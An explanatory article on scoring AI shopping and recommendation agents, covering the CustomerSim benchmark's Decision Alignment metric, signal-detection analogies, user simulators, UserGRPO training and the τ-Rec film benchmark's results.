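# Scoring whether an AI agent's final choice fits a user's hidden constraints

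## The agent, the offers and the hidden constraints

Software agents that run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now shop, book travel and pick films for people. An agent gathers options by searching or talking to a seller, then chooses one or none. For twenty years, designers of recommender systems, the programs that suggest products or songs, could assume that a person would make the final choice. In *Who Are We Recommending To?*, a position paper from Spotify, Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluation has to change when an agent makes that choice. Clicks and viewing time mostly measure human engagement. They propose checking instead whether the chosen item meets the user's own criteria, such as a budget or a date.

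That check is harder than it sounds, partly because users leave some of their criteria unsaid and partly because an agent can fail in more than one way. Suppose Ruth wants a laptop. She will not pay more than $900 and, because she carries it to work every day, she will not take anything heavier than 1.5 kg. She would also like a bright screen. The shop stocks four machines:

| Laptop | Price | Weight | Screen | Acceptable to Ruth? |
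|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | $850 | 1.4 kg | bright | yes |
| Birch | $780 | 1.3 kg | dim | yes |
| Cedar | $820 | 2.2 kg | bright | no, too heavy |
| Elm | $1,100 | 1.1 kg | bright | no, too expensive |

The price cap and the weight limit are *dealbreakers*, so a laptop that violates either one is unacceptable, whatever its other merits. The bright screen is a *preference*. Ruth would like one but doesn't require it, so the dim Birch is still acceptable. The items that satisfy her constraints, here the Alder and the Birch, form the *acceptable set*, or A, which test designers list or compute in advance. A requirement is a *hidden constraint* if at least one party to the conversation does not know it. For example, the weight limit is hidden if Ruth tells the shop her budget but forgets to mention weight.

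The *chooser* is the agent whose final decision is scored. It may play Ruth or act on her behalf. The *recommender* is whoever suggests options, such as the shop's sales assistant. The laptops it recommends during the conversation make up the *offered set*, or R. If the chooser ends the task without choosing anything, that is an *abstention*.

Whether a requirement is a dealbreaker or a preference matters because only dealbreakers shrink the set of acceptable choices. In *CustomerSim*, a test in which language models play shoppers, Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues (2026) instruct the shopper that it may accept a product that meets every dealbreaker but misses a preference, though a product that meets both is better. One invented customer, Crystal, needs machine-washable jeans under $50 and would prefer a slim fit, but her list of acceptable products includes a "Baggy Low-Rise Boyfriend Jean".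 In *τ-Rec*, a test of agents that recommend films, Narasimhan and Narasimhan (2026) let soft preferences affect how the user talks but leave them out of the score. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel assistants, gives hard and soft preferences separate satisfaction scores.

### Five ways to finish

Say the sales assistant shows Ruth's agent the Birch and the Cedar. Taking the Birch is a correct acceptance, even though its screen is dim and the better Alder never came up; the agent answers only for the offers it received. If the assistant shows the Cedar and the Elm instead, the right thing to do is leave. Crossing the offers with the agent's decision gives every possible ending:

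| | Chose an acceptable item | Chose an unacceptable item | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R includes an acceptable item** (Birch, Cedar) | Correct acceptance: takes the Birch | False acceptance: takes the Cedar and passes over the Birch | Missed acceptance: leaves, though the Birch would have done |
| **R includes no acceptable item** (Cedar, Elm) | Cannot happen | False acceptance: takes the Cedar or the Elm when it should have left | Correct rejection: leaves |

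The cell stays empty only if the chooser picks from what the seller offered, and language models do not always do this. In one transcript from Pruksachatkun and colleagues, GLM-4.6V tried to add a "Basic Laptop for Freelance Writing" to its cart in its first message, before the salesperson had recommended anything.

False acceptance comes in two forms, and Ruth ends up with the wrong laptop in both. If the Birch was on offer, the agent was right that it could buy a laptop but chose the wrong one, and comparing the two more carefully would have prevented the mistake. If the choice was between the Cedar and the Elm, no comparison would have helped, because the agent needed to be willing to buy neither. A developer who wanted to fix the agent would need to know which mistake it was making, and a single count of bad purchases would not show this.

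A single success rate doesn't show whether an agent is too timid or too rash. In the film test of Narasimhan and Narasimhan, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 27.5% of attempts and Qwen3-32B in 27.1%. But Gemini was too timid, ending 67% of its attempts without recommending any film. Only 5 of the 60 tasks had no valid answer, so in most of those attempts there must have been a film it should have recommended. Qwen recommended films more often but was too rash, and in 21% of attempts it recommended one without checking that the user's streaming services carried it.

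### Words from the radar room

The names of these endings come from signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions about whether something is really there. The psychologist John Swets borrowed the idea from radar experts of the Second World War and adapted it to human decision making, according to the Association for Psychological Science's award profile *John Swets*. The textbook case, described in Hanover College's online lesson *Signal Detection Theory*, is a radar operator on the south coast of Britain who watches dots on a screen, some of them enemy aircraft and some only weather, and has to decide whether to alert the nearest air base.

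If the operator raises the alarm when the aircraft are real, it is a *hit*, and the defenders may meet the enemy before it reaches land. Keeping quiet when the aircraft are real is a *miss*, and the bombers may catch the defending planes on the ground. Raising the alarm over weather is a *false alarm*, which burns scarce fuel and tires the pilots. Keeping quiet about weather is a *correct rejection*, which lets everyone rest. For a shopping agent, a hit is called a correct acceptance, a miss is a missed acceptance, a false alarm is a false acceptance, and a correct rejection is still a correct rejection.

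The operator's two-by-two table doesn't quite fit the agent's choice. The operator has two possible answers and the sky has two possible states, but an agent offered several laptops has to decide which one to buy as well as whether to buy. Suppose it buys the Cedar when the Birch was also on offer. This is both a miss and a false alarm, because the agent passed over a good laptop and bought a bad one. The operator's table would count it as a hit, because there was something worth buying and the agent bought.

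Psychologists who study police line-ups faced this problem well before anyone tested shopping agents. A line-up usually holds one suspect, who may or may not be guilty, and about five "fillers" whom the police know to be innocent. The witness can pick the suspect, pick a filler or reject the whole line-up, and the culprit is either present or absent. As Yang, Burke and Healy (2025) explain in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, this makes a three-by-two table, and researchers have argued for years about how to fit it into a theory made for two-by-two tables. One proposal that Yang and colleagues review splits the witness's task into detecting whether the culprit is present and then identifying who it is. The same split separates the two kinds of false acceptance. Taking the Cedar is a failure of identification when the Birch was available and a failure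 of detection when the only alternative was the Elm.

The parallel is inexact because a line-up contains at most one culprit, while a shop may offer three laptops that would all suit Ruth. Also, a witness can still pick an innocent suspect when the culprit is absent, so six outcomes can occur in the line-up table, compared with five in the shopper's table.

### Knowing the constraints and having to find them

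Tests that share this scoring can measure quite different abilities, depending on what the chooser knows at the start.

In an *adherence* test, the chooser is given the constraints and the seller is not. In CustomerSim, for example, the model that plays the shopper has its dealbreakers and preferences in its instructions. The salesperson, another language model with a product search tool, gets this information only from the shopper. The shopper then puts a product in the cart or ends the conversation. Even with the full list in its instructions, the shopper can still drop a requirement. In one transcript, a shopper running on ChatGPT listed moisture-wicking fabric among its must-haves. The salesperson warned that none of the sweatpants in stock carried that label and suggested a viscose blend as the closest option. The shopper bought it in the next message.

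In an *elicitation* test, the chooser has to discover the constraints. If Ruth tells her assistant "a laptop under $900, please" and the assistant buys the Cedar, this is again a false acceptance, in the same cell of the table as before, but this time the cause is that the assistant never asked about weight. People do leave such requirements out. *τ-Rec-Books* (Narasimhan and Narasimhan, 2026) cites a collection of 11,348 human conversations about films in which users volunteered only 36% of their first requirements about genre, era or origin. They gave 52% in answer to a question and 12% only after seeing a suggestion.

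One test measures how much an agent's success depends on how it learns the user's requirements. The agent searches a catalogue of up to 20,000 books, talks to a user, and submits one book or none. Each request comes in three versions, which have the same requirements and right answers and differ only in how the agent learns the requirements. On requests that the catalogue could satisfy, four agents succeeded on average 97.5% of the time when the user volunteered every requirement, 75.6% when the agents had to ask for some of them, and 28.3% when the user never stated at least one and the agents could infer it only from the books the user turned down. Since the requirements and right answers were the same in each version, the drop comes from the difficulty of finding out what the user wants, which an adherence test would not detect.

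A second difference is that the agent in this kind of elicitation test finds the books, proposes them and makes the final pick itself. No separate seller limits what it sees, so the set of offers depends partly on how well it searches. An abstention is therefore correct only if nothing in the whole catalogue fits. An agent that abstains because it searched badly and missed the one suitable book has failed, whereas a shopper in CustomerSim who never hears of the one suitable laptop is right to abstain.

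### Simulated customers and real blame

In nearly all of these tests, Ruth is a *user simulator*, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, give the main reasons for using one: it is cheap, it takes up nobody's time, and researchers can repeat an experiment or rerun it with one trait of the user changed. Recruiting people for every new version of an agent costs too much, and the results are hard to compare from one round to the next. Replaying old transcripts is no substitute either, because a new agent may behave differently from the old one and ask something the transcript contains no reply to, as Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*.

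In CustomerSim the simulator makes the choice, so its mistakes are what the researchers want to measure. In an elicitation test the simulator plays the user, and its mistakes affect the score of the agent being tested. Zhou and colleagues warn that a simulated user may sound natural while it approves broken work or overlooks an important requirement. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested one customer-service agent on 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with one simulator and 75.9% with another. For the book test, Narasimhan and Narasimhan by default simulate the user with a fixed-rule program instead of a language model. When they used two language models instead, the tested agent's success rate fell by 10.2 points with one and 7.4 points with the other. The language models revealed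 every requirement they were free to reveal in only about half the conversations, compared with 85% for the program.

This is one reason to be wary of plain task success, and sales figures are an even worse measure. If Ruth's agent comes back without a laptop, the shop records no sale, whether the assistant showed it only heavy machines or the agent turned down a suitable Birch. If it comes back with the Cedar, the shop records a sale, but Ruth has a laptop she will not carry. Pruksachatkun and colleagues avoid task success for a similar reason, because both the shopper and the sales agent affect it. They pair every shopper with the same sales agent and judge the shopper's decision against what the sales agent recommended.

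A purchase can fail at more points when more parties are involved. In *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulate a market in which a buyer sends a request through a personal agent, competing platforms each propose an item, the agent draws up a shortlist, and the buyer picks from it or declines. For each buyer, they track one product that the real customer behind the data had bought and rated highly. That product reached the pool of candidates in roughly a fifth of cases when the buyer had to commit to a single platform first, compared with nearly nine tenths when the agent could ask every platform. Buyers who decline in the single-platform market have therefore often had no chance to see the product, and a purchase count would not distinguish them from fussy buyers.

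Researchers who have only the outcome must reread the conversations to work out what caused a failure. For *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a benchmark of customer-service agents, two annotators went through 194 conversations line by line, labelling what the simulated users said, and found errors serious enough to make the task fail in only 4. Real customers may cause more trouble. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), which sorts failed conversations by cause, agents succeeded with human users 61% of the time, and 75% once the researchers excluded failures caused by the user or the test environment. A log of the offers saves some of this work, because comparing R with A shows whether the chooser had any acceptable option.

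## Checking the choice against a list of acceptable items

CustomerSim, by Pruksachatkun and colleagues at Salesforce Research and the University of California, Los Angeles, turns this comparison into a score. When a conversation ends, the shopper gets one point or none, based on what the salesperson recommended, what the shopper did and which products are on the shopper's list of acceptable items. The score doesn't depend on how well the shopper argued or how politely it declined.

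Lists like this were first used to grade sellers. For *Salespeople vs SalesBot*, Murakhovs'ka, Laban and colleagues (2023) took catalogues of about 30 products each and marked by hand every product that suited a given set of shopping preferences, which was 4 on average. Fifteen professional salespeople and an AI sales agent, SalesBot, then tried to sell to a shopper simulated by ChatGPT. The professionals made correct recommendations 54% of the time and SalesBot 44%. When the researchers read the failures, they found that some sellers had persuaded the shopper to go over its budget. The shopper was partly responsible, since it had been instructed to weigh each offer against all its preferences and could have refused, but the scoring counted these failures only against the seller. CustomerSim extends the same set-up and uses the list to grade the shopper instead.

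### Why a list and not a rating

The usual alternative is to have people, or another language model, rate the simulated customer. Gromada, Kasicka and colleagues did both when they tested a bot that sells phones for the telecoms company Orange, in *Evaluating Conversational Agents with Persona-driven User Simulations based on Large Language Models* (2025). Three team members rated 104 conversations from 1 to 5. The simulated customers averaged 4.89 for staying true to their personas, the character descriptions they had to play. A language model then rated all 5,200 conversations and gave more than 99.7% of them a 4 or a 5.

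The customers may really have been that good, but if nearly all of them get top marks, the marks can't separate a better simulator from a worse one. It is also hard to tell whether the raters agree. The three raters gave identical persona ratings 82% of the time, but the ratings varied so little that Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was only 0.05 out of 1. A persona rating also covers the whole performance, so a shopper who sounds like a thrifty pensioner for ten turns and overspends in the eleventh might still do well. Bao and Wang (2026), in *EVAL4SIM*, make the broader complaint that most evaluations of simulated people rely on language-model judges, whose single scores are opaque and have little grounding in how people behave.

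The Salesforce group had started with a model as the judge. In *Models are Worse at Persona-Following than You Think*, Pruksachatkun, Wu and Xiong (2025) had it mark each final decision 0 or 1 for consistency with the shopper's preferences and dealbreakers. Its marks agreed well with those of human markers, at a Cohen's kappa of 0.8 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Of 40 conversations in which Mistral-3.1-Small played the shopper, 65% contained a critical error, such as a wrong decision or a failure to mention a requirement. A kappa of 0.8 still means that a person would reverse some of the judge's verdicts, and anyone who repeats the test has to run the judge again.

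With a list, people decide just once, before any conversation, which items are acceptable. After that, scoring a decision means looking up a product name. Two research groups that score the same conversation with the same list and the same record of offers should get the same answer, even if one of them would dispute the list's contents. The drawback is that making the list takes labour. Pruksachatkun and colleagues had to specify the personas' requirements by hand, and they say this gets harder as the personas become more complex.

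### One point or none

For a single conversation C, the verdict is:

$$
\mathrm{DA}(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \neq \varnothing,\ a \in R \text{ and } a \in A \\ 1 & \text{if } a = \varnothing \text{ and } R \cap A = \varnothing \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here *a* is the shopper's final action, which is either the product it puts in the cart or ∅ if it leaves with nothing. R is the offered set, A is the acceptable set, and R ∩ A contains the products in both. *Decision Alignment* (DA) is the share of conversations that score 1.

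The first line describes a correct acceptance, which requires the shopper to buy a product that the salesperson recommended and that is on the list. A shopper therefore gets no credit for buying a suitable product that the salesperson never recommended. The shopper knows the stock only through the salesperson, so if it names a product the salesperson never mentioned, it is guessing or making things up.

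A salesperson's recommendation doesn't by itself make an item acceptable either. In one transcript, a shopper running on Qwen wanted a rugged laptop for outdoor work. The salesperson found nothing suitable in the shop and, at the shopper's request, named some models to look for elsewhere. The shopper then tried to add one of them, the Getac B360, which the salesperson had called the best fit, to its cart. The shop didn't sell it, so it could not be on a list of acceptable items drawn from the shop's catalogue.

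The second line describes a correct rejection, where the shopper left and R contained no acceptable items. A shopper that leaves before hearing any offer also meets this condition, since an empty R has no items in common with A. All other endings score 0.

A includes both products that suit the shopper perfectly and products that are only acceptable, and the formula gives either kind the full point. This fits the shopper's instructions, which let it settle for a product that misses a preference. Without that permission, the shopper could reasonably hold out for something better, so it would be hard to call its departure a mistake.

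### Crystal's jeans

Crystal, for example, is a customer who needs machine-washable jeans under $50. Her persona describes an 82-year-old who volunteers at the library and runs errands. She would like a slim fit and a durable fabric such as cotton or denim, but she requires neither. Her acceptable set has four items: the Stovepipe Mid-Rise Jean, the Baggy Low-Rise Boyfriend Jean, the Mid-Rise The Boot Jean and the Low-Rise Flare Jean. If the shop also sold a pair for $68, that pair would not be in the set because it exceeds her price limit.

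| The salesperson recommends | Crystal's shopper | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stovepipe, Baggy | buys the Baggy | 1 | on the list and on offer |
| Baggy, the $68 pair | buys the $68 pair | 0 | over budget |
| Baggy, the $68 pair | leaves | 0 | the Baggy would have done |
| the $68 pair | leaves | 1 | nothing acceptable on offer |
| the $68 pair | buys it | 0 | over budget |
| Baggy | tries to buy the Flare | 0 | on the list but never on offer |

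In the first conversation the Stovepipe would also have scored 1, whichever of the two came closer to the slim fit that Crystal wanted.

### The shop and its customers

The benchmark has 468 products in five categories: women's clothing, men's clothing, laptops, smartwatches and games. Pruksachatkun and colleagues cleaned up real product data, added photographs and wrote in details that take some interpretation, such as fabric properties that matter to a customer with sensitive skin.

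The 360 personas began as synthetic profiles that follow the make-up of the US population. Each persona then received a set of product attributes, such as material or fit, some as preferences and others as dealbreakers. GPT-4o helped polish the wording without changing the constraints. Because the constraints started as product attributes, they are easy to compare with a catalogue, which would be harder if they had been drawn from free text.

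Some personas have an empty acceptable set because no product in the shop meets their constraints. A shopper with one of these personas can score only by leaving without buying, however many products the salesperson shows. These personas help identify shoppers that always buy something. Without them, leaving would be correct only when the salesperson showed no suitable product.

Every shopper deals with the same salesperson, which runs on GPT-5.2 and can consult a buying guide and search the catalogue. Each search returns the four products that best match the query. The salesperson's searches depend on what each shopper tells it, so the shoppers don't all see the same offers.

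The shoppers get a lot of help. The open models receive worked examples, such as a $120 watch that fails a $100 limit and a $90 watch without GPS that passes because GPS is only a preference. For men's clothing, the prompt includes notes on fabrics, such as that cotton usually doesn't wick moisture. So a shopper mostly has to compare each offer with a short list of requirements and act on the result, and rarely has to work out what its persona wants.

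### How the models scored

Every model got more than a quarter of its decisions wrong:

| Shopper | Men's clothing | Women's clothing | Laptops | Watches | Games | Stated overall | Mean of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.6 | 0.603 | 0.625 | 0.647 | 0.897 | 0.750 | 0.731 | 0.704 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.597 | 0.771 | 0.593 | 0.880 | 0.776 | 0.723 | 0.723 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.416 | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.483 | 0.650 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
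| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.506 | 0.507 | 0.370 | 0.558 | 0.460 | 0.480 | 0.480 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.373 | 0.812 | 0.397 | 0.390 | 0.208 | 0.417 | 0.436 |

The last column averages each model's category scores, which reverses the reported order of the top two models. Pruksachatkun and colleagues give ChatGPT-5.6 an overall score of 0.731, but its categories average 0.704, below Claude Opus 4.8's 0.723. Weighting the categories by their number of personas (77, 73, 27, 83 and 100) doesn't resolve the discrepancy, since it gives ChatGPT-5.6 0.719 and Claude 0.747. With either method, the gap between the two models is small enough that chance could explain it. Gemma 3's stated average is also slightly off, possibly because of a misprint in its surprisingly high score for women's clothing.

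The researchers suggest that the two leading models have different strengths, because Claude did better on women's clothing and ChatGPT-5.6 did better on laptops. The evidence for laptops is weak, since there were only 27 laptop personas and ChatGPT-5.6 led by just one or two conversations. Claude led by about eleven conversations on women's clothing, so that difference is more likely to be real.

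### Shoppers that give in

The typical failure is leniency, where the shopper states its requirements clearly, hears that a product doesn't meet them, and buys it anyway. One shopper running on Gemma wanted a hiking watch for under $560 with GPS tracking, a long battery life and a rugged build. The salesperson listed four watches, advised against all of them and suggested looking elsewhere. The shopper then asked for the closest option in the catalogue, which was a $215 Pebble that needed a phone for its GPS and had no rugged specification. The salesperson pointed out these shortcomings both before and after the shopper asked, but the shopper replied "Great!" and bought the watch.

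The shopper scores zero on DA, and the salesperson, who did the job well, is not penalized. ChatGPT's purchase of the viscose-blend sweatpants is a more debatable failure, because the blend also contained nylon and spandex, which the fabric notes link to moisture-wicking.

Shoppers also respond to the salesperson's tone. Pruksachatkun and colleagues saw this lead some shoppers to make unsuitable purchases and others to turn down products that their personas should have accepted. The second mistake is easier to miss when reading a transcript, because a shopper that declines to buy looks careful.

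Language models seem to be much better at acting out a decision than at making one. In *RealWorldShop* (2026), a test of shopping assistants, the simulated user is told what to do at every turn, such as reject a recommendation or confirm a purchase, and only has to put it into words. It scored 0.94 for matching the intended action. A CustomerSim shopper has to decide for itself whether to reject or confirm. The two tests use different models and measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the contrast fits transcripts like the one about the hiking watch.

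Leniency matters beyond the benchmark because developers use simulated customers to train sales agents. If the simulated customers give in to pressure, the agent will learn to apply it, even though real customers ignore or punish it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) gives this as a reason to study simulators' decisions.

Real customers may often be careless too, and some researchers simulate careless users on purpose. In *COMPASS* (2025), a test of how well agents optimise within constraints, half the simulated users often overlook violations in the agent's plan, and 80% accept its suggestions without asking it to verify them. The researchers set this carelessness through the prompt, so they know which users have it. CustomerSim's shoppers, however, have instructions to check each offer against their dealbreakers. When they don't, the carelessness is unintended, and a developer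 who uses them to test a sales agent will not know when to expect it.

### Sounding human and deciding well

A shopper can also make the right decision and still imitate a customer poorly. In a transcript about wedding rings, a category the current benchmark leaves out, a shopper running on Gemini rightly refused everything on offer because of its style requirements and $730 limit. It then kept talking long after saying goodbye and began discussing its own character, Francisco Rodriguez, in the third person. Under DA, this would still count as a correct rejection.

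Pruksachatkun and colleagues therefore measure language separately, using 515 conversations between human shoppers and an AI as a baseline. The shoppers tended to open with a general request and reveal their requirements gradually, and 37% of their sentences were complete and grammatical. Gemma 3 included about two more criteria in its first message than the shoppers did, and 93% of its sentences were complete.

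The researchers tried to make the models talk more like people by adding style instructions to the prompt, which they call human steering. Gemma 3's share of complete sentences fell to 83%, and its DA fell from 0.417 to 0.249. The paper's abstract describes this as nearly halving adherence, but the drop is 40% on those figures. The drop is smaller, from 0.342 to 0.246, without women's clothing, where the unsteered score may be a misprint. GLM-4.6V's DA also fell, from 0.517 to 0.388. Qwen3's DA hardly changed in the results table, from 0.480 to 0.485, but the paper's text reports a clearer rise, from 0.460 to 0.508.

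The change of style may have affected what GLM bought partly because the new prompt disrupted its use of tools. GLM tried to end 58% of its watch conversations in the first turn, up from 3%. These attempts evidently earned it little credit, since it scored only 0.169 on watches. On laptops, its rate of malformed tool calls rose from 30% to 78%. Disrupted tool use can't explain what happened to Gemma 3, which made fewer malformed calls under steering and never ended a conversation in the first turn.

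Another possibility is that the style of the conversation changes the offers. With the style instructions, Gemma 3 went from giving about two more criteria than people in its first message to giving about one fewer. A salesperson who knows less is likely to suggest more unsuitable products, and a shopper that buys too readily will then make more mistakes, even if its judgement is no worse than before. For example, if a shopper always buys the first product it hears about, its DA is just the share of first recommendations that happen to be acceptable, so it will score higher if it gives the salesperson more criteria. This limits how far DA separates the shopper from the seller. Bad offers don't count against the shopper in any one conversation, but the average over many conversations still depends on how often the offers make the decision easy.

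Giving fewer criteria can't be the whole explanation, however, because ChatGPT-5.6 also gave about one fewer than people did and had one of the two highest scores. A shopper that gives fewer criteria at the start can apparently still score well if it checks each offer properly.

Gemma 3's swing from too many criteria to too few also resembles a problem described in *RealUserSim*, a framework that builds simulated users from records of real chatbot conversations. Without instructions on how to behave, language models are too formal to pass for real users. When given hand-written instructions, they exaggerate the behavior described, some far more than others.

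### Training a shopper with UserGRPO

Pruksachatkun and colleagues had more success with training. Their recipe, UserGRPO, adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts the same task several times and learns from the differences. Here the model plays the same shopper in eight conversations, and each conversation earns a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to talk and act as it did in the conversations that beat the group's average, and less likely to repeat the others. The reward is a weighted average of six parts:

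| Part of the reward | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Decision alignment | a final decision that DA counts as correct |
| Reasoning quality | reasoning that fits the persona's constraints and the final decision, according to a language-model judge |
| Language | wording that a classifier finds closer to human shoppers than to the untrained model |
| Action format | valid tool calls |
| Response length | messages that are not excessively long |
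| Interaction length | a conversation with more turns |

So although DA itself needs no judge, the training still uses one for the reasoning.

Each conversation gets a single reward, and the training applies it to everything the shopper wrote. If Crystal's shopper asks a sensible question about washing instructions early on and later buys the $68 jeans, the question gets the same low reward as the purchase. Over many conversations, sensible questions should still earn higher rewards on average, because they should appear more often in conversations that end well. The researchers use a single reward because the final decision depends on the whole conversation, including the shopper's questions and reasoning. *Customer-R1* (2025) instead trains a simulated shopper on each next step, which shows the model more precisely where it went wrong but requires knowing what the right next step would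 have been.

Another weakness of comparing attempts is that if all eight shoppers buy the wrong jeans, the decision part of the reward is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from it. It therefore helps if the model can already get some decisions right. In experiments with *UserRL*, a framework for training agents with simulated users, an initial round of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, was critical for later gains from reinforcement learning. UserGRPO also starts this way. The researchers first fine-tuned Gemma 3 for 100 steps on shopping conversations in which they had rewritten the shopper's side, using real shoppers' dialogue as a guide. They then ran 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which took about five and a half hours on two GPUs. They trained only on women's clothing and kept the other four categories for testing.

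The paper reports that UserGRPO raised DA from 0.417 to 0.652, a gain of 23.5 points. But these two averages cover different categories. The 0.417 includes women's clothing, and the 0.652 does not. On the four categories that the model had not trained on, the results were:

| Category | Untrained Gemma 3 | After fine-tuning | After UserGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men's clothing | 0.373 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
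| Laptops | 0.397 | 0.593 | 0.654 |
| Watches | 0.390 | 0.578 | 0.602 |
| Games | 0.208 | 0.798 | 0.780 |
| Mean | 0.342 | 0.625 | 0.652 |

The paper understates the gain, which is 31 points in a like-for-like comparison. On the same four categories, ChatGPT-5.6 averages 0.724 and Claude Opus 4.8 0.712. A 4-billion-parameter model trained only on women's clothes came within about 7 points of both.

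Fine-tuning accounts for 28 of the 31 points of improvement, and the reinforcement learning that gives UserGRPO its name adds fewer than 3. The paper gives the fine-tuned model's overall score as 0.623 in the table and 0.636 in the text, but the extra gain from reinforcement learning is small on either figure. If each of the 287 personas in these categories shopped once, reinforcement learning corrected about five more decisions than it made wrong, which is too few to be confident that it helped. The trained shopper still sometimes accepts unsuitable products or gives in to a discouraging salesperson.

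Training also did not make the shopper sound more human, although both stages were partly meant to. Before training, Gemma 3 gave 2.2 more criteria in its first message than people did. After UserGRPO, it gave 2.7 more, and the share of its sentences that were complete rose from 93% to 98%. An earlier version of the paper, which called the benchmark SalesSim, reported that UserGRPO improved both decisions and language. In the current results, only the style instructions made any model's language more human, and Qwen3 was the only model whose decisions did not get worse as a result.

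## Testing whether an assistant can find constraints it was never told

A CustomerSim shopper starts with a full list of requirements, but an assistant working for a real customer rarely gets one. Researchers who address this problem score the assistant on whether it can work out what the user needs and then commit to a suitable item.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) made an early case for such tests in *UserBench*, arguing that people often make a request before they have worked out what they want, reveal their preferences gradually, and hint at them instead of stating them. In their travel test, a user who wants a direct flight might mention only a packed schedule and a wish to spend less time in transit. In the main version of the test, the best model drew out 26% of the users' preferences by asking about them.

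τ-Rec, the film test by Narasimhan and Narasimhan, controls more strictly what the assistant can learn and when. An agent talks to a simulated user, searches a catalogue and submits one film through a tool that ends the conversation. A program then checks the film against everything the user required, including whatever the user never mentioned.

### Volunteered, told when asked, or never told

Each requirement in τ-Rec carries a tag that controls when the simulated user may reveal it. If Ruth were a user in such a test, her requirements could work like this:

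| Tag | What the user does | Ruth's version | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer | states it in the opening message | "under $900" | remember it |
| On ask | states it only if asked about that attribute | gives her weight limit if the assistant asks about weight | ask |
| Hidden | never states it, but turns down items that violate it | refuses the Cedar | infer it from refusals |

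An assistant can infer a hidden requirement from the proposals a user rejects. Suppose it knows only Ruth's budget and proposes the Cedar, and she says no. The Cedar is within her budget, so she must have rejected it for another reason. The other two laptops in her price range, the Alder and the Birch, are both much lighter, which suggests that the Cedar is too heavy. In a shop with four laptops, one refusal is enough to suggest the reason. In a large catalogue, the Cedar would differ from the other laptops in dozens of ways, and the assistant would have to choose its next proposals so that Ruth's answers ruled some of them out. It also has to make those proposals in conversation, because submitting an item ends the attempt.

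### How τ-Rec marks an attempt

Every film in the catalogue has typed fields, such as a runtime in minutes, an age rating and a list of streaming services. Each requirement is a condition on one of these fields, for example a runtime of at most 120 minutes or a rating of G or PG-13. The program looks up the film's fields and tests the conditions, so the scoring needs no language-model judge, and nobody has to decide film by film what suits a given user. However, the test can't include requirements that the catalogue has no field for, such as "something my father would have liked".

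The score for an attempt is a product:

$$
\text{score} = \text{constraint score} \times \text{policy score}
$$

Both parts run from 0 to 1. The constraint score covers the user's requirements. The policy score covers seven rules of conduct, each of which applies only to some tasks. The agent must submit its film through the proper tool, recommend only one, avoid films the user has already seen, check the user's streaming services, keep adult films from younger users, disclose sponsored films and admit when nothing fits. In their experiments, Narasimhan and Narasimhan count an attempt as a success only if the agent meets every requirement and follows every rule that applies. An agent that names the ideal film in the chat but never submits it fails. Success in τ-Rec therefore covers more than Decision Alignment does, because an agent can choose well and still fail by breaking a rule of conduct.

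In five of the 60 tasks, no film in the catalogue meets all the requirements, and the agent must explicitly abstain instead of recommending one. An agent that always abstained would therefore succeed on only 8% of the tasks.

### Succeeding every time

An agent may solve a task on Monday and fail the same task on Tuesday, because both its own output and the simulated user's wording can vary. To measure consistency, Narasimhan and Narasimhan use pass^k, the probability that an agent solves the same task in all of k independent attempts. The measure comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents. If an agent makes m attempts at a task and s of them succeed, the estimate is a fraction worked out for each task and then averaged over all the tasks:

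$$
\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\binom{s}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}
$$

pass^k is the share of all possible sets of k attempts at a task in which every attempt succeeded. If an agent solves a task in three of four attempts, pass^1 is the ordinary success rate, 0.75. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts avoid the failure, so pass^2 is 3/6 = 0.5. The only set of four attempts includes the failure, so pass^4 is 0.

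Tests of code-writing models often use pass@k instead, the chance that at least one of k attempts works. The same agent would have a pass@2 of 1, since any two of its attempts include a success. That measure suits a programmer who can test several versions and keep the one that runs, but it is less useful for Ruth, who wants to buy one laptop and might not notice the problem until she has carried it to work.

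### What the film test found

The catalogue holds 153 films from 2025 and 2026, which Narasimhan and Narasimhan picked to be newer than the models' training data. They tested six models in nine configurations, some of which differed only in how much the model reasoned before acting, and ran each task four times. GPT-5 mini played the user. In 13 of the 60 tasks the user volunteered everything, in 32 the agent had to ask for something, and in 15 the user never stated at least one requirement. Seven of the nine configurations did as follows:

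| Agent | One attempt (pass^1) | All four (pass^4) | Volunteer tasks | Ask tasks | Hidden tasks | No film recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, maximum reasoning | 0.571 | 0.350 | 0.865 | 0.586 | 0.283 | 0.229 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, high reasoning | 0.560 | 0.383 | 0.827 | 0.609 | 0.222 | 0.230 |
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 0.551 | 0.350 | 0.891 | 0.516 | 0.333 | 0.218 |
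| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.537 | 0.350 | 0.923 | 0.523 | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0.712 | 0.414 | 0.167 | 0.446 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.275 | 0.138 | 0.500 | 0.289 | 0.050 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.271 | 0.117 | 0.481 | 0.281 | 0.067 | 0.433 |

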